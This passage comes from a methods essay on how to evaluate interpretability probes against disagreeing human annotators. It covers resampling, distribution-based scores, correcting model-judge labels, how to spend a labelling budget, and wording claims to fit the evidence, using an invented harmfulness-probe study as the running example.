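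Even the two-way interval is probably too narrow here, since five annotators are a small sample. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) notes that the bootstrap typically works better with 20 or more observations. The standard formula for the mean of five values gives a margin of about 12 points for the annotators alone. It is therefore best to print all five scores beside the interval.

Some similar schemes leave out lasting differences between annotators. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating summaries, resamples annotators separately for each item. Annotator E might then be drawn twice for one prompt and not at all for the next, so the effects of E's habits largely cancel out. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) resamples individual ratings to calculate an interval for alpha, which treats two ratings by the same annotator as unrelated.

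Pandita and colleagues used the DICES safety ratings to measure how much it matters whether conversations share the same raters. They simulated one model that answered as people did and another with 30% of its responses changed at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 if each conversation had its own raters and 0.045 if the same raters rated every conversation. When they changed only 20% of the responses, the difference was significant with 25,000 ratings if each conversation had its own raters, but with shared raters it was not significant even with 50,000, the most they tried.

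Resampling should follow the way the researchers collected the labels. If groups of annotators each labelled a separate batch of items, the researchers should draw batches first, then items and annotators within each batch. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, resamples whole sections of text for its agreement scores because the researchers chose sections, not single responses, for repeated labelling.

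Two-way resampling can draw the same annotator more than once, and agreement statistics should leave out pairs of these copies because they agree perfectly. With five annotators, a fifth of the pairs will be copies on average, and including them would raise a raw agreement of 80% to 84%.

A researcher comparing two probes should score both on every draw and record the difference. A strict annotator often lowers both scores, so the interval for the difference can be much narrower than the interval for either score.

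### Scoring a probe against the distribution of labels

Instead of using the majority label, a researcher can compare the probe's probabilities with the annotators' vote shares. If pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ is the probe's probability for it, then

cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ), where mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2

Lower is better for both. The table uses logarithms to base 2 and a prompt that 60% of annotators called harmful.

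| Probe's probability of "harmful" | Matches the majority | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Tie | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.77 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | Yes | 3.99 | 0.23 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the last three rows. Cross-entropy penalizes near-certainty heavily and has no upper limit, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 1. The lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how divided the annotators were, so papers should report that minimum too. They should also state whether they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, because both are called "JSD" and a divergence of 0.14 is a distance of 0.37.

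With few annotators, cross-entropy is the safer choice because its expected value is lowest when the probe predicts the true share, however few people vote. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises a probe for the randomness of a small panel. For example, if the true share is 60%, a probe that outputs exactly 0.6 will have an average divergence of about 0.09 from the votes of three annotators.

A poor score may also come from how the researcher trained the probe. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts from theory that training on majority votes makes a classifier's probabilities less accurate as the number of labels per item grows. The researcher should therefore train a second probe on the unmerged labels before concluding that the activations carry no information about disagreement.

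Whether to use these scores at all depends on why annotators disagreed. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) treat disagreement as noise in tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document. They treat it as information in tasks that draw on people's beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, where they warn against forcing agreement. They retell a case in which researchers who focused on high agreement about television violence put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

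Kraus and Kroll accept that subjective tasks also contain mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of models of disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. This distinction suggests using a different score for each cause of disagreement.

| Main cause of disagreement | How to score the probe |
|---|---|
| Label errors | Correct the labels and use ordinary accuracy, since a vote share would count slips as opinions |
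| Ambiguous items | Use the distribution of labels |
| Unclear instructions | Clarify them and relabel before scoring |
| Stable differences between people | Use the distribution, plus a score for each annotator or group |
| Unsettled concept | Score against each definition separately |

### Correcting labels from a model judge

When a model judge has labelled a large test set, a small human sample can correct the probe's score. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

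estimate = average match with the judge on all items + average of (match with people − match with the judge) on the human sample

Suppose a probe matches the judge on 90% of 10,000 replies. People then label 500 replies chosen at random. The probe matches the judge's labels on 450 of these and the human labels on 410. The correction is (410 − 450)/500, or −8 points, so the estimated match with people is 82%.

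The uncorrected 90% has a margin of only about 0.6 points, but it estimates how the judge would label the replies, not how people would. If the judge and the people disagreed on 60 of the 500 replies, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the 500 human labels alone. The correction helps mainly by removing the judge's bias. The gain in precision over the human labels alone is equivalent to adding about 125 more of them.

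The sample doesn't have to give every item the same chance, but the researcher must know the chances. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the general form as

Ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the value based on the judge, Yᵢ is the value based on people, Sᵢ is 1 if people labelled item i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance of choosing that item for people to label. The estimate is the average of Ỹᵢ. A researcher could ask people to label every reply on which two judges disagree and a tenth of the others. Each correction from the second group would count ten times.

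Wang and Li tested whether keeping a judge's probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, helps. They used three models and three datasets (news opinion, hate speech and protests) to estimate how the labels varied with factors such as a news outlet's political leaning. Without any human labels, using probabilities gave smaller errors in only five of the nine comparisons. With the correction above, it reduced errors in all nine, by 3% to 21%.

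The correction can still do worse than ignoring the judge. For hate speech, the typical error was 5.2 percentage points using human labels alone. With the correction, it rose to 5.8 and 5.6 for two of the models, even when the researchers kept the probabilities. A variant called design-based supervised learning first uses the human sample to learn how the judge's output relates to people's labels. With probabilities as input, it beat human labels alone in all nine comparisons. A simpler safeguard is to multiply the judge's terms by a weight between 0 and 1, where a weight of 0 removes the judge's influence.

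These methods correct the judge towards whatever human labels the researcher collected. If one person labelled each of the 500 replies, the 82% estimates the match with single annotators, and disagreement between annotators still affects it. For cases where experts are scarce, *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* proposes a statistical model that combines a few expert labels with many from crowd workers. The model is meant to give less bias than the crowd labels alone and less random error than the expert labels alone.

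### More items or more annotators

Studies of how to spend a labelling budget reach opposite conclusions, largely because they measure different things.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers. In the earlier example, the 10-point gap in accuracy between two probes shrank, at a kappa of 0.60, to 7.7 points against single labels and 9.3 against majority votes of three. If the probes' mistakes are independent, the measured gap is 2.7 times its standard error with one label on each of 300 items, but only 1.9 times with three labels on each of 100 items, because the loss of items outweighs the gain in label quality.

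Their result can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier, if merging labels happens to help most where the better classifier is right, or if unlabelled items are expensive. The last condition often applies to interpretability, since researchers may have to write disputed items by hand. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the general advice with experiments in which rating n documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

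Other studies favour more annotators per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between models using five datasets. For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, nearly always with more than ten per item. Measures that used the full distribution of labels gained most from extra annotators. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible on a fixed budget. These numbers may not apply to probes, because the simulated models in *Forest vs Tree* gave as many responses per item as the people did, whereas a fixed probe gives one score.

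In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how annotators confuse the three inference labels, using the part of ChaosNLI from SNLI. Estimates from five labels on each of 1,000 items were unstable. Estimates from 100 labels on each of 50 items, the same total number of labels, still varied but on average came close to the estimate from the full dataset. Their model assumes that all annotators are equally skilled, so the result does not cover differences between annotators.

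The standard error also depends on how many different people do the labelling, even if the number of labels per item stays the same. In the invented example, five people each label 400 prompts. If 100 people each labelled 20 instead, the total would still be 2,000 labels, and every prompt could still have five. The part of the standard error due to the choice of annotators would fall from about 4 points to about 1. However, the researcher would learn little about any one person's rule from 20 labels, and would have more people to train.

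| Purpose | How to spend the budget |
|---|---|
| Finding the more accurate of two probes | One label on each of many items |
| Measuring agreement and finding disputed items | Several labels on each item in a random sample |
| Scoring against label distributions | Ten or more labels on each of fewer items |
| Generalising to other annotators | Many people, each labelling a share of the items |
| Training a probe | Usually one label on each of many items |

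The advice on training follows *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) and holds only if annotators' accuracy is above a threshold. A project with several of these aims can split its budget, for example by getting one label each for most items and five labels each for a random 200.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues rank knowing what would have happened in one particular case above the evidence from probes and interventions, as a third level. Even if a researcher could establish that a certain change would have made a model refuse one jailbreak prompt, the finding would apply only to that run. A description that predicts a feature's activity on new text supports a claim about prediction, which is weaker than the claim that the feature stands for the concept described.

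Labels add further distinctions. The table runs from the most modest wording to the boldest, using harmfulness and a written policy P.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The probe predicts the majority label of these annotators on agreed items" | A score on new agreed items, and the share of items left out |
| "The probe predicts the majority label of these annotators" | Scores on agreed and disputed items |
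| "The probe predicts how people like these annotators label prompts" | Scores against each annotator, and an interval from two-way resampling |
| "Layer 20 carries information about harmfulness, as policy P defines it" | Labels made under P, and success on items where P conflicts with rival definitions and surface cues |
| "Changing this direction changes how often the model refuses" | An intervention that has more effect than equally large random changes |
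| "Through this direction, the model's refusals depend on harmfulness as P defines it" | Interventions on items that separate P from its rivals |
| "This mechanism computes harmfulness" | Presence, dependence, specificity and generality, plus evidence that people accept P as what "harmful" means |

A claim doesn't need support for every row above it. The claim about changing how often the model refuses needs no harm labels if the researcher can count refusals reliably. It becomes a claim about harmfulness only when the researcher calls the direction a harmfulness direction.

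### An overstated claim, rewritten

Suppose the abstract of the invented study reads:

> Layer 20 computes harmfulness. A linear probe detects harmful prompts with 95% accuracy, and steering along its direction makes the model refuse.

The 95% comes only from the 300 prompts on which at least four annotators agreed, and the steering test has no bearing on what the direction represents. A version that fits the evidence, with invented steering results, would be:

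> A linear probe on layer 20 predicts whether five annotators, following the attached instructions, called a prompt harmful. It matches their majority on 95% of the 300 test prompts on which at least four agreed (95% interval 93% to 97%) and on 63% of the 100 on which they split three to two (54% to 72%). These intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 0.58. The probe agrees with individual annotators on 66% to 92% of prompts, with an average of 82% (74% to 90%, resampling prompts and annotators). Adding the probe's direction to the activations raises refusals on 200 harmless prompts from 3% to 61%, while random directions of the same size raise them to at most 5%, so the direction can cause refusals. The experiments did not test whether the model normally uses this direction, or whether it tracks harm or only violent wording.

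That is too long for most abstracts, but a shorter version can keep the main limits: "A linear probe on layer 20 matches annotators' majority harm labels on 95% of clear prompts and 63% of disputed ones, and adding the probe's direction can make the model refuse harmless requests." The title and conclusion should make no stronger claim than this.

### Cost and large effects

An ordinary interpretability project can usually afford to follow this checklist. Much of it takes only a few sentences, and some datasets already include every annotator's label. Where new labels are necessary, five annotators can each label 400 short prompts in about 17 hours of combined work, at 30 seconds per label. Expense is a bigger problem for long transcripts or tasks that require experts, such as judging whether a model is deceiving someone. A team that can't afford several experts can still label a small random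 sample twice, or use the more modest wording.

A more technical objection, often correct, is that large effects survive noisy labels. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the errors can change the gap between two probes' accuracies by at most 2e, even in the worst case. With 10% of labels wrong, they can't reverse an observed gap of more than 20 points. Label noise also can't plausibly explain why removing the sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8B lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did.

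But researchers can still misidentify what a large effect represents. The near-perfect probes in *False Sense of Security* failed on most of the harmless rewrites, even though the original labels may have been perfectly accurate. When an effect is large, a researcher can reasonably put less effort into narrowing the interval and more into items that distinguish between the competing explanations.

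### Proposals for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu want every interpretability paper that uses causal language to state in the abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. In eight of the ten papers they examined most closely, a good score on a measure such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour fully or partly took the place of a statement of assumptions.

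Lin and Liu's own labels illustrate why a rule should be easy to apply. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders had a low kappa of 0.26 and a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.14. A gap that large means one coder gave some of the labels more often than the other. They differed over whether informal remarks about limitations counted as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that current papers don't state assumptions clearly, which would further support their proposal, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were vague. A section dedicated to assumptions would help in either case, because coders can easily see whether a paper has one.

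Joshi and colleagues ask researchers for more exact information: the quantity they want to know, the kinds of intervention that would reveal it, and the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. The last is the most useful for disputed concepts, because researchers would have to write "harm or violent wording" where their tests can't separate the two. But it takes more expertise than Lin and Liu's list, and researchers can only include rival explanations they have thought of. James's recommendations cover the labels, including the annotators' training, the spread of their answers and examples of ambiguous items.

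None of these proposals alone covers a claim that rests on both labels and interventions. Lin and Liu's list is the easiest to extend, by adding two assumptions about labels. The first is that the reference labels capture the concept the researcher names, which researchers can test using disputed items. The second is that the annotators' errors are unrelated to the probe's. New annotators can test this by relabelling the items the probe appears to get wrong and a sample of those it appears to get right.
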